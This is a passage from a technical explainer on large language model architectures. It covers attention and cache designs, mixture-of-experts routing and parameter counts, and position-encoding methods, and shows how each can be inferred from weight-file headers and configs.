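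These results don't necessarily contradict Google's. MiniMax also found little difference on short texts, and it tested conversions of its own model, which might do worse than a model trained with windows from the start. But the results show how a developer who relies on standard benchmarks could miss the damage. MiniMax had already made this mistake with an earlier model that mixed full and linear attention, and saw the deficit in multi-step reasoning only at a larger scale.

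MiniMax kept full attention in all 62 layers of the M2 models, though it predicted in its report that more efficient kinds would become more relevant as contexts grew. It soon switched to sparse attention, which its M3 model, from June 2026, uses in 57 of 60 layers and the successor released in October uses in all 60.

### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in its V2 model. Instead of sharing keys between heads, MLA stores one compressed vector per token and rebuilds every head's keys and values from it. If *x* is a token's vector, the layer computes

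$$c = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad k_h = [\,W^{K}_h c\,;\; r\,], \qquad v_h = W^{V}_h c$$

Here *c* is the compressed vector, and *r* is a short part of the key that encodes the token's position. Both are computed from *x*, and all heads share the same *r*. The cache holds only *c* and *r*.

Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has 61 such layers. Its config lists 512 numbers for *c* and 64 for *r*, so each token takes 61 × (512 + 64) × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes, or 68.6 KiB. Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5* lists the same compressed size and describes all 61 layers as full attention. The config also lists 64 key-value heads, and the model does rebuild 64 sets of keys and values, but using that number in the GQA calculation, with keys of 192 numbers and values of 128, would give 2,440 KiB per token, about 36 times too much.

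K2.5 uses the DeepSeek design for MLA, so the dimensions in its config imply these tensors in each layer:

| Tensor | Shape | Where the dimension comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Query compression | 1,536 × 7,168 | |
| Query expansion | 12,288 × 1,536 | 64 heads × (128 + 64) |
| Key-value compression | 576 × 7,168 | 512 + 64 |
| Normalization of *c* | 512 | |
| Key-value expansion | 16,384 × 512 | 64 heads × (128 + 128) |
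| Attention output | 7,168 × 8,192 | 64 heads × 128 |

The pair of compression and expansion matrices is easy to recognize. The normalization vector covers only *c*, so its length shows how the 576 numbers are divided between *c* and *r*.

These shapes even determine the number of heads, which the shapes of a GQA model can't do. Let *n* be the number of heads, *p* the length of the part of each key that comes from *c*, and *u* the length of each value. A query must be as long as a key, so the three large matrices give

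$$n(p + 64) = 12{,}288, \qquad n(p + u) = 16{,}384, \qquad nu = 8{,}192.$$

Subtracting the last equation from the second gives *np* = 8,192. The first then gives 64*n* = 4,096, so the model has 64 heads.

MLA may also be better than GQA in quality. Raschka cites DeepSeek's V2 tests, in which MLA did slightly better than full multi-head attention. He would have liked the tests to compare MLA and GQA at their actual cache sizes.

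Zyphra's ZAYA1-8B computes attention inside the compressed space, which saves arithmetic as well as memory. Because compression makes attention less expressive, the model first uses small convolutions to mix the compressed queries and keys of neighbouring tokens. Raschka reports that this design beat MLA at comparable compression, though the people who proposed it ran the experiments. The design would appear in the weight file as convolution filters next to unusually narrow query matrices.

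### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

MLA makes each cache entry smaller, but every new token still attends to all earlier ones. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) limits attention to a selection. Each layer has a small extra network, the indexer, that scores every earlier token. In DeepSeek's formula, the score of earlier token *s* for current token *t* is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h} w_{t,h}\, \max(0,\; q^{I}_{t,h} \cdot k^{I}_{s})$$

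where the indexer has its own short queries, one key per token, and a weight *w* for each of its heads. The layer keeps the tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention over those alone. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, the indexer has 32 heads of 128 numbers and selects up to 2,048 tokens, as Raschka lists. With a million tokens of text, the main attention step would read about one earlier token in 512. The indexer still has to score all of them, so the cost keeps growing with length, only much more slowly.

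DSA makes the cache slightly larger because it must also store the indexer's keys. GLM-5 from Z.ai has 78 MLA layers with the same compressed size as Kimi K2.5's. Its MLA entries take up 87.75 KiB per token, and 78 index keys of 128 numbers each add 19.5 KiB, which gives the 107.25 KiB listed in Raschka's gallery. GLM-5.2 stores fewer index keys by reusing one indexer's selection in the next three layers. Its 93 KiB per token is enough for the MLA entries and 21 index keys, so about 21 of the 78 layers should have their own indexer.

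An indexer is easy to spot in a header because it needs matrices that ordinary attention lacks: one for its queries, one for its single key and one for the head weights. Their dimensions give the number and length of its heads. The number of tokens to select has to come from the config, because the same matrices would work for 500 tokens or 5,000. If a reader set that number somewhat too high or too low, the model would probably still produce sensible text, so the mistake would be harder to notice than a wrong head length.

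Developers can add DSA to a model after its main training. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 this way, and a derivative of MiMo-V2.5 uses DSA in its nine global layers, with GQA instead of MLA. The derivative's cache figure is 2.25 KiB higher than the original's, exactly the size of nine index keys of 128 numbers each.

### Linear and recurrent layers

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. Each head keeps a matrix *S*, updates it once per token and reads from it with the query. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) both use the update

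$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\, D_t\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

The factor *D* fades the old memory. The keys have length one, so the next factor removes a fraction *β* of what the memory held under the current key, and the last term writes the same fraction of the new value in its place. In Gated DeltaNet, *D* is one number per head. KDA has a separate number for each dimension of the key, so parts of a head's memory can fade at different rates. The abstract of *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's report on KDA, describes this as a more effective use of limited memory.

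Mamba-2, which NVIDIA uses in its Nemotron models, comes from a different line of research but has a similar form. In the same notation, its update is roughly

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

It fades the old memory and adds to it, but does not first erase what was stored under the key.

A fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text. Raschka explains that Gated DeltaNet retrieves specific content less precisely than full attention, which is why Qwen's models keep one full-attention layer after every three linear ones. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes how some developers combine linear layers with a few full-attention layers, while others combine them with sliding-window layers. The sliding-window combination keeps total memory constant however long the text is.

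Developers disagree about whether such hybrids match full attention. *Kimi Linear* claims that its hybrid outperforms full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. After working with an earlier hybrid, MiniMax wrote that it had found no efficient variant that reliably matched full attention in production. Both developers are defending their own choices, and they tested different kinds of linear layer. *Kimi Linear* at least compares a hybrid with full attention directly, and Moonshot trusted the result enough to build its largest model on KDA.

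Linear layers are usually easy to identify from their tensors, more so than sliding-window layers, which differ far less from ordinary attention. Before the update, linear layers typically pass the queries, keys and values through short convolutions, which mix each number with its values for the last few tokens. The filters appear as tensors with one very small dimension, often 4. Some models also add short convolutions to ordinary attention, so the filters alone don't prove that a layer is linear. The gates are better evidence. Gated DeltaNet and KDA need a matrix that produces *β*, with one output per head, and Mamba-2 has no equivalent. Gated DeltaNet and KDA can be told apart by the fading gate, which has one output per head in Gated DeltaNet and one per key dimension in KDA.

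Counting attention tensors can still mislead when layers share attention weights or reuse keys and values. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes Zamba2, whose 7B version has 81 layer positions, mostly Mamba-2. Thirteen of them also use attention and share attention weights, so the file needs fewer than 13 sets of attention matrices. In Gemma 4 E2B, the first 15 layers compute their own keys and values, and the other 20 reuse those of the most recent earlier layer of the same type, local or global. These 20 layers need no key or value matrices, but the header wouldn't show which earlier layer's keys and values each one reuses.

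### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, combines KDA and MLA. According to config values published by SemiAnalysis, 24 of its 93 layers use MLA (every fourth layer from 4 to 92, plus layer 93), and the other 69 use KDA. The two kinds of layer have different tensors, so the same pattern should be visible in the header alone.

The MLA layers have the same compressed size as those in Kimi K2.5, so the cache for all 24 of them grows by 24 × 576 × 2 bytes, or 27 KiB, per token. If all 93 layers used MLA, it would grow by 104.6 KiB. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each KDA head keeps one 128 × 128 matrix instead of a cache. With 96 heads, that takes 3 MiB per layer at 16 bits and 207 MiB for all 69 layers, whatever the length of the text. An MLA layer's cache reaches 3 MiB after about 2,700 tokens, so KDA uses more memory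 than MLA for short texts but much less for long ones. At a million tokens, the whole model needs about 27 GiB, compared with 105 GiB if every layer used MLA.

K3's MLA layers also have an output gate and no position encoding. Moonshot claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* attributes this to the combined changes, including those to the expert layers and the training data, so the figure doesn't show how much KDA contributed.

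*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reads the same layout from K3's config and notes that Kimi Linear, which has 1/58 as many parameters, follows the same pattern. It argues that hybrids are settling on about one full-attention layer in four, the median of the seven 2026 models it counts. That is a small sample, and other recent hybrids differ. One model in Raschka's gallery, from October 2026, has 63 KDA layers and only nine MLA layers.

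When Moonshot moved from K3 to K3.1 Pro in November, it kept all 69 KDA layers and replaced the 24 MLA layers with gated DSA, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The new layers still store MLA's compressed vectors. Their 24 index keys add 6 KiB per token, bringing the total to 33 KiB.

### DeepSeek V4's compressed attention

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, shortens the cache itself by merging groups of neighbouring tokens into one entry, whereas MLA keeps one small entry for every token. Two forms of merging alternate through the model. Heavily compressed attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens, which reduces a million tokens to about 8,000 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them. Compressed sparse attention (CSA) merges far fewer tokens at a time and uses an indexer like DSA's to select which entries to read. Both also attend to a sliding window of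 recent, unmerged tokens, which preserves detail in nearby text.

Raschka doesn't give the size of CSA's groups, but the cache figures suggest four tokens. V4-Flash, the smaller model, has 21 CSA layers, 20 HCA layers and two with only a sliding window, and its growing cache is 6.72 KiB per token. This matches the expected size if CSA merges four tokens at a time, each merged entry holds 512 numbers, and each CSA entry also has an index key of 128. A CSA layer then stores an average of 160 numbers per token and an HCA layer stores four, so nearly all of the growing cache is in the CSA layers.

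The following table compares the models discussed above, counting only the part of the cache that keeps growing as the context gets longer. At a context of 1,048,576 tokens, each figure in the last column is also the total in GiB.

| Model | Layers with a growing cache | Numbers per token in each layer | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62 GQA | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 248 KiB |
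| GLM-5 | 78 MLA with DSA | 512 + 64 + 128 = 704 | 107.25 KiB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61 MLA | 512 + 64 = 576 | 68.6 KiB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 MLA with DSA | 704 | 33 KiB |
| Kimi K3 | 24 MLA | 576 | 27 KiB |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 9 GQA | 4 × (192 + 128) = 1,280 | 22.5 KiB |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 21 CSA and 20 HCA | about 160 and 4 | 6.72 KiB |

DeepSeek reports that with a million tokens of context, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor V3.2, which used MLA with DSA. V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. In exchange, compressed attention loses some detail about individual tokens. Raschka notes that DeepSeek published no test of compressed attention on its own. V4 did well on retrieval from long texts, but it also had better data, a different optimizer and the hyper-connections described in the previous section. He considers the design efficient for long contexts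 but not necessarily better than MLA in general.

A reader with V4's header could probably tell the two kinds of layer apart, because CSA needs an indexer and HCA doesn't. The header may not show the group size, however. If the model learns a separate weight for each position in a group, the tensor holding those weights would have a dimension of 4 or 128. If it only averages the tokens or weights them by content, no tensor shape would depend on the group size, and the reader would need the config to find it.

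## Mixture-of-experts layers and routing

In most large open-weight models, attention accounts for only a small part of the weights. Kimi K2.5's attention matrices, whose shapes are listed in the previous section, hold 6.2 billion of its roughly one trillion weights. Almost all the rest are in its feed-forward networks. K2.5 uses mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, which have many feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

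This lets a developer add weights to a model without adding much computation. Between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, Z.ai raised the number of experts per layer from 160 to 256 and made each expert larger, but still used nine per token. Raschka reports that the total number of weights rose from 355 billion to 744 billion. The number of active parameters, the weights used to process one token, rose only from 32 billion to 40 billion.

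### How the router chooses experts

The router is a small matrix with one row for each expert. Multiplying it by a token's vector *x* gives one number *θ* per expert, and the software turns these numbers into scores with one of two functions:

$$\text{softmax:}\quad s_i = \frac{\exp(\theta_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} \exp(\theta_j)} \qquad\qquad \text{sigmoid:}\quad s_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\theta_i)}$$

*E* is the number of experts. Softmax scores sum to one, so raising one expert's score lowers all the others. Sigmoid scores each expert separately, between zero and one.

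The software then picks the *k* experts with the highest scores, runs the token through each of them, and adds up the results in proportion to the scores. If *T* is the set of experts it picked and *f* stands for an expert's feed-forward network, the layer's output is

$$y = f_{\text{shared}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, f_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in T} s_j}$$

The shared expert processes every token, regardless of the router's scores. Some models have several shared experts and some have none. The constant *λ* scales the routed experts' contribution.

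Softmax and sigmoid both increase with *θ*, so on their own they pick the same experts, but they weight them differently. If *k* is 2 and the top two experts have *θ* values of 2 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while sigmoid gives them 0.64 and 0.36.

Without correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn very little. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a study from Amazon, describes a remedy that DeepSeek also uses. The software adds a bias to each expert's score and picks the experts with the highest totals, but it computes the weights *g* from the original scores. After every training step, it raises the bias of experts that received too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that received too many. The biases stay fixed in the finished model.

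### Experts in the header

The router's shape gives the number of experts. K2.5 has 384 experts and a hidden size of 7,168, so its routers should be 384 × 7,168. The expert matrices confirm the number. Some files store each expert's matrices separately, while others stack a layer's experts into one tensor with the number of experts as its first dimension.

The number of rows in the router can differ from the number of experts with matrices in the file. Meituan's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, listed in Raschka's gallery, routes each token to 12 experts, chosen from 768 ordinary ones and 128 "identity" experts, which return the token's vector unchanged. Identity experts need no weights, so the router should have 896 rows while the file contains matrices for only 768 experts. The number of active parameters varies from token to token, because tokens routed to more identity experts use fewer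 weights.

The expert matrices also show how wide each expert is. Each of K2.5's experts shrinks the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 2,048, whereas the feed-forward networks in the dense Granite model counted earlier expand it from 4,096 to 32,768. Shared experts usually have their own tensor names and no row in the router. The weight files may not show how many shared experts there are, because two side by side do the same calculation as one twice as wide, and a developer can store them as a single network.

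Dense layers, which have no experts, are just as easy to spot because they have no router and only one feed-forward network. K2.5 has one, at the start. In StepFun's 600-billion-parameter model, the first three layers and the last are dense. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, a study from Ant Group, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that replacing the first few expert layers with dense ones had only a minor effect on quality. They recommend doing so because it reduces the total number of weights and eases routing imbalances.

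The load-balancing bias appears as a vector with one number per expert, named "e_score_correction_bias" in DeepSeek's code. Its presence shows how the developer balanced the experts, and an unusually high value marks an expert whose own scores were too low to attract its share of tokens. The vector also suggests sigmoid scoring. K2.5 and a 295-billion-parameter Tencent model in Raschka's gallery both use the bias with sigmoid scoring.

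### Latent experts

Several developers now run the experts in a smaller dimension than the rest of the model. In this design, which NVIDIA calls LatentMoE, one matrix compresses the token's vector, the routed experts process the compressed vector, and another matrix expands their combined output to the hidden size. NVIDIA's *Think Smart About Sparse Compute* explains that compressing the vector by some factor shrinks the expert weights and the data sent between processors by about the same factor. NVIDIA uses this reduction to add more experts and raise *k*.

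Nemotron 3 Ultra compresses vectors from 8,192 numbers to 2,048 and has 512 routed experts per layer, each 5,120 wide, according to Raschka's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Latent MoE*. With two matrices per expert, its 48 expert layers hold 48 × 512 × 2 × 2,048 × 5,120 = 515 billion weights, which fits the published total of 550 billion. At the full hidden size, the same experts would need about 2.06 trillion. At the compressed size, three matrices per expert would give 773 billion weights, more than the published total, so these experts can't be gated networks like Granite's.

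Muse Spark Open compresses less, from 8,192 numbers to 4,096. A header would show this in the matrix shapes. In models of this kind, the router takes the full vector as input, so its matrix should have 8,192 columns, while the experts' input matrices have only 4,096. Each layer also has compressing and expanding matrices, which ordinary MoE layers lack. In NVIDIA's models, the shared expert works at the full hidden size, so its input dimension differs from that of the routed experts, but Muse Spark has no shared expert.

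The size of one expert in Muse Spark Open can be calculated from the model's published sizes, even without a header. SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* gives 816 billion weights in total and 42 billion active. The difference, 774 billion, is nearly all in the experts that a token doesn't use, which are 248 out of 256 in each of 62 layers. Each expert therefore has about 50.3 million weights. That fits either three matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 or two of 4,096 × 6,144, and only the header or the code would show which the model uses.

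### Counting the active parameters of Kimi K2.5

K2.5's experts are gated, with three matrices each. A copy of the config on Hugging Face gives the dimensions, so one expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44.0 million weights. That copy also lists an MTP layer, but Lockwood notes that K2.5 has none, so the count leaves it out. The table gives the language model's weights in billions and excludes small normalization vectors and biases.

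| Part | Calculation | Stored | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 60 layers × 384 experts × 44.0M | 1,014.69 | 21.14 |
| Shared experts | 60 × 44.0M | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Routers | 60 × 384 × 7,168 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Dense feed-forward network in layer 1 | 3 × 7,168 × 18,432 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Attention | 61 layers × 101.1M | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Output head | 163,840 × 7,168 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
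| Input embedding | 163,840 × 7,168 | 1.17 | one row |
| **Total** | | **1,026.41** | **31.69** |

Together, the 384 routed experts in each of 60 layers hold 1.01 trillion weights, or 99% of the model. A token uses eight of them plus the shared expert in each layer, or 23.8 billion expert weights across all layers. These counts are consistent with the rounded figures of 1 trillion total and 32 billion active weights that NVIDIA (2026) lists for the model.

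The stored column can be calculated from the header alone, but the active column depends on *k*, which isn't in the tensors. If K2.5 used four routed experts per token instead of eight, every tensor would have the same shape, but the active expert weights would fall to 13.2 billion and the active total to 21.1 billion. A reader with only the header would know how much memory K2.5 needs but could misjudge its computation per token by a third or more.

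The number of experts doesn't determine *k* either. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 384 routed experts per layer, like K2.5, but uses six of them. Two Poolside models have 256 each, and the smaller one uses eight while the larger uses ten.

K2.5's published figure of 32 billion active parameters is also precise enough to show that *k* is eight, because each additional routed expert adds 2.64 billion. A developer that keeps its weights private is unlikely to publish such a figure. The width of the dense layer is a weaker clue, but it doesn't depend on the developer's statements. At 18,432, the layer is exactly nine times as wide as one expert, so it requires as much arithmetic as eight routed experts and one shared expert. The listed dense width of Ant Group's test model, described below, is 13.3 times that of an expert, and the model uses 13 experts per token. However, matching the two kinds of layer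 is only a convenience, and a developer could choose any width.

### Routing rules outside the tensors

The tensors also don't show which scoring function the router uses, and in K2.5 a wrong guess would be obvious. The biases were fitted to sigmoid scores, which range from zero to one. Softmax scores for 384 experts average only 0.0026, so even small differences between the biases would outweigh them. The software would then pick nearly the same experts for every token, and the text would probably be nonsense. In a model without biases, the software would still pick the right experts after a wrong guess but weight their outputs incorrectly, and the reader might take longer to notice.

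K2.5's config sets the scaling factor *λ* to 2.827. Leaving it out would cut the routed experts' contribution to 35% of its proper size without changing the shared expert's. The value is very close to the square root of eight. Averaging eight unrelated vectors of equal length shrinks the result by about that factor, so Moonshot probably chose *λ* to undo the shrinkage.

A model may also limit which combinations of experts a token can use. The developer divides the experts into groups, and the router first picks the best groups and then the best experts within them. This reduces communication if each group is on a different machine. K2.5's config has settings for such a limit, but both are 1, so there is one group and no restriction. The tensors would look the same if there were eight groups.

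In the Amazon study, the software rescales each row of the router to a fixed length every time it runs, so only the row's direction affects routing. Muse Spark normalizes each expert's output before combining the outputs. If this normalization, like that of the model's queries and keys, has no learned scale, it leaves nothing in the file.

The methods that balance the experts during training mostly leave no tensors either. Sarkar and colleagues add random noise when the router selects candidate experts, so that experts just below the cutoff are sometimes included. They also keep a small penalty for uneven routing within a single text. Neither is needed to run the finished model, but someone training a successor would want to know about both. K2.5's config contains a penalty of this kind, with a strength of 0.001. It may only be a default from DeepSeek's code, since the software ignores it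 when generating text.

DeepSeek V4 uses hash-based routing, in which a fixed rule assigns experts to tokens. If the software computes the assignments with a formula, the rule is in the code, not the weight file. If DeepSeek instead stored the assignments as a lookup table, with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each expert assigned to that token, the header would show *k*, which it doesn't for an ordinary router. V4 uses six routed experts per token, so the table would have six columns.

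### How much compute sparsity saves

The most direct measurement of how much compute experts save comes from Tian and colleagues, who trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an MoE needs to reach the same loss. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.) They first found good learning rates and batch sizes for each compute budget, because the best settings differ between dense models and MoEs. Then they varied the total number of experts from 2 to 256 while holding the computation per token constant.

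Having more experts helped at every budget. The lowest loss always came from the sparsest models, which used 0.8% of their experts for each token, and the advantage over dense models grew with the budget.

To test their formula at a larger scale, the team trained an MoE with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the MoE averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks against 44.0 for the dense model. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters, so the MoE needed about a seventh as much compute as the dense model.

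That is strong evidence for a large saving, but weaker evidence for a factor of exactly seven. The comparison uses only one pair of models, and the paper is inconsistent about which finished with the lower loss. If the dense model did, the true factor is a little under seven. The models' scores also differ much more on some individual tests than on average. The MoE scored 51.8 to the dense model's 35.4 on one coding test, but 35.7 to 48.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

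Researchers have disagreed about whether the saving lasts as models grow. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it shrinks beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to the earlier study's fixed amount of training data. MoEs do best with more data and less computation per token than dense models, so the larger ones would have been undertrained. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses theory to examine when extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents, in which case the saving would stay at a roughly fixed factor. The Ant Group measurements suggest that the factor grows, but the main experiments stop at 3 × 10²⁰ operations, far below the budget of a frontier model.

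Sparsity also appears to combine well with the looped layers described earlier. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fits a formula to models with both features. The formula predicts a lower loss with eight experts than with a dense network at budgets of 5 × 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations. The paper also finds that sparser models keep benefiting from additional passes through the looped layers for longer.

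The best width for an expert is less clear. Tian and colleagues found the lowest loss with experts between a sixth and a quarter as wide as the hidden size, though poor load balancing shifted the optimum towards wider experts. In the Amazon runs, narrowing the experts helped until they were about five-eighths of the hidden size, but halving the width again brought little or no further gain. K2.5's experts are two-sevenths of the hidden size, slightly wider than the range Tian and colleagues found best.

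These savings are all in arithmetic, and a sparse model uses its hardware less efficiently. Every expert has to be in memory even though each token uses only a few, and the processors spend time sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results. Sarkar and colleagues combined a scaling law, fitted to models with up to 79 billion parameters, with a model of how fast each design runs on NVIDIA's B200 processors. For a fixed number of operations, sparser designs always had lower loss within the range they tested. But on 512 processors, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per operation as the least sparse one, and the design with the narrowest experts took 2.66 times as long as the one with the widest.

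These times are predictions from a model whose average error in predicting hardware efficiency stayed under 15% in each set of tests. The team also trained models of up to 250 billion parameters and confirmed that the ranking of designs changes when the budget is measured in hardware time instead of operations. A 1.70-fold slowdown would reduce Ant Group's sevenfold saving to about fourfold. The slowdown relative to a fully dense model could be larger, because Amazon compared sparser MoEs with less sparse ones.

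The best design also depends on the cluster. Sarkar and colleagues found that, given 32 processors and five days, a moderately sparse model would reach a loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one. A rival who copied the expert count and width from another developer's header may therefore be copying choices that partly reflect that developer's hardware.

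## Position encoding and context extension

A transformer needs position information to take word order into account. Its feed-forward networks, including experts, process each token separately, and the attention formula gives the same result whatever order the earlier tokens came in. In a one-layer model without position information, the last word of "the dog chased the cat and barked" would get the same vector if "dog" and "cat" changed places.

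Developers encode token position in several ways. In *Why Every LLM Uses RoPE (Even When It Doesn't Extrapolate)*, Singh tests four of them by training tiny transformers to predict the previous token in a random sequence, where the content of the tokens doesn't help. Sinusoidal encoding, from the original 2017 transformer, adds a fixed pattern of waves to the token embeddings. A learned encoding like GPT-2's adds a separate trained vector for each position. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, at a fixed rate for each head. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), the usual choice today, rotates the queries and keys.

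Only one of the four methods, the learned encoding, needs its own weights. In GPT-2 these form a table with 1,024 rows, one for each position, so the header shows both the method and the longest text the model can process. The software can calculate the other three from fixed formulas when it runs.

### Rotary position embedding

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. A head of *d* numbers has *d*/2 pairs, numbered from 0. For a token at position *m*, the software rotates pair *i* through an angle of *mω<sub>i</sub>*, where

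$$\omega_i = b^{-2i/d}$$

and *b* is a constant known as the base. If the query is at position *m* and the key at position *n*, the pair's contribution to the attention score is

$$(R_{m\omega_i} q_i) \cdot (R_{n\omega_i} k_i) = q_i \cdot R_{(n-m)\omega_i} k_i$$

where *R* stands for a rotation through the angle in its subscript. The positions themselves drop out and only the distance between the tokens remains, so the same phrase gets the same scores at the start of a text as in the middle.

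Each pair comes back to its starting angle after a fixed number of tokens, its wavelength:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{2\pi}{\omega_i} = 2\pi\, b^{2i/d}$$

The fastest pair completes a full turn every 6.3 tokens, whatever the base. In a head of 128 numbers, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens with a base of 10,000 and about 5.1 million with a base of 1,000,000. Fast pairs help the model distinguish neighbouring tokens, and slow pairs help it distinguish near tokens from far ones. In the configs Modular prints, TinyLlama has a base of 10,000 and a context of 2,048 tokens, and a Qwen3 model has a base of 1,000,000 and a context of 40,960 tokens.

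The header normally contains no sign of these rotations. The base, the share of each head that rotates and any adjustment for long texts are set in the config or the model code. The config usually gives the base as "rope_theta". Modular warns programmers not to copy these settings from a sibling model, because the model can load without errors and then fail on long texts.

Early Llama files in Hugging Face's format are more informative because they include a small vector of rotation speeds for each layer. The vector's second entry is *b*<sup>−2/*d*</sup>, so a reader could calculate the base *b* from it.

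The code also determines which numbers form a pair. Some programs pair neighbours, and others pair each number in the first half of a head with its counterpart in the second half. Both give the same result if the rows of the query and key matrices are in the matching order. This is one reason a program that converts weight files may rearrange those rows.

### Partial RoPE

Many models rotate only part of each head, so the remaining numbers can be used to match content in the same way at any distance. Qwen's card for Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, lists heads of 256 numbers, of which 64 rotate, so *d* in the formulas is 64. ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B*, a third-party list of specifications, gives a base of 10 million, so the slowest pair has a wavelength of about 38 million tokens.

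The query and key matrices would have the same shapes if all 256 numbers rotated. In multi-head latent attention (MLA), the tensor shapes in the header do show the size of the separate part of the key used for position encoding, which is 64 numbers in DeepSeek-V3. But they don't prove that the model rotates this part of the key. Kimi K3 stores 64 extra numbers per token in its MLA layers, even though those layers have no position encoding.

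### Inkling's learned position bias

Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, uses a position-encoding method that leaves tensors in the weight files. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), each attention layer has a fourth matrix, besides those for queries, keys and values, that produces a short vector *r* for each token and head. The tensor names that vLLM expects are "wr_du" for this matrix and "wq_du", "wk_dv" and "wv_dv" for the other three.

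A second tensor holds a learned vector *p* for each possible distance between two tokens, up to a limit *E*. In code from Hugging Face (2026), the score for a query at position *i* and a key at position *j* in head *h* is

$$\frac{q_{i,h} \cdot k_{j,g(h)}}{d} + \begin{cases} r_{i,h} \cdot p_{i-j} & \text{if } i-j < E \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *g(h)* is again the key head that query head *h* uses. The first term compares content, and the second favours some distances over others. Since *r* depends on the current token, a head can look one word back for one token and 50 words back for another.

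The copy of the config in *RedHatAI/Inkling* has no RoPE settings. It sets the length of *r* to 16 and the number of query heads to 64, so the fourth matrix should be 1,024 × 6,144. The distance tensor should be 16 × 1,024 in the global layers and 16 × 512 in the local ones. Together, these tensors hold about 416 million weights across 66 layers, or 0.04% of the model.

The shapes of the fourth matrix and the distance tensors show two settings that most models' attention tensors don't. Dividing the fourth matrix's 1,024 outputs by 16 gives the number of query heads, 64. The smaller distance tensor's 512 columns match the length of the local layers' sliding window.

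In Inkling's global layers, the position bias stops at 1,024 tokens. Tokens farther back remain visible but get no position term (Raschka, *inkling architecture benchmark notes*), so the layers attend to them by content alone. Modular's *RelativeLogitsMask*, a separate implementation of this kind of bias, also applies no bias beyond its limit.

Inkling also sharpens attention in its global layers on very long texts. For a token at position *n*, the software multiplies both terms of the score by

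$$\tau_n = 1 + 0.1 \ln \max\!\left(1, \frac{n}{128{,}000}\right)$$

which has no effect up to 128,000 tokens and rises to 1.21 at 1,048,576. As a text grows, each query competes over more keys, so its attention tends to spread more thinly. Larger differences between the scores counteract this. The two constants come from the config, and Hugging Face's *Inkling* (2026), the documentation for the model's code, gives different defaults: no sharpening and a maximum of 131,072 tokens. Someone with the weights and the public code but no config might therefore run the model without an adjustment that it needs for its longest texts.

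Thinking Machines Lab reports that relative encoding performed better than RoPE and extrapolated better to longer sequences. Raschka would like to see a controlled test, and for now the claim depends on the developer's word. The company did keep the design in Inkling 2 Mini, which also has a learned position bias.

### Layers without position encoding

A layer with no explicit position encoding is called a NoPE layer. It can work because each token in a decoder-only model attends only to itself and earlier tokens. After the first layer, a token's vector depends on which tokens came before it, so later layers can use those vectors to recover order indirectly.

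The most common arrangement in recent models puts RoPE in the local layers and NoPE in the global ones. At least eight models in Raschka's gallery from June to November 2026 have it, including Muse Spark Open, Domyn Edge and a 30-billion-parameter coding model from Cohere. In a local layer, the distance between a query and a key can't exceed the window, so a longer text doesn't produce new rotation angles. The global layers have no rotations. A developer can therefore lengthen the context without changing the RoPE settings, though the model still has to process many more keys. The 501-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier for its capped logits combines this arrangement with scaled queries, perhaps for the same reason as Inkling.

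There is less evidence about how much the arrangement improves quality. Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) found that RoPE, NoPE and QK-Norm each had strengths and weaknesses on long texts. They also report that existing RoPE methods have performance limits at extended lengths. These limits give developers a reason to try alternatives, but the popularity of one alternative doesn't show that it's the best.

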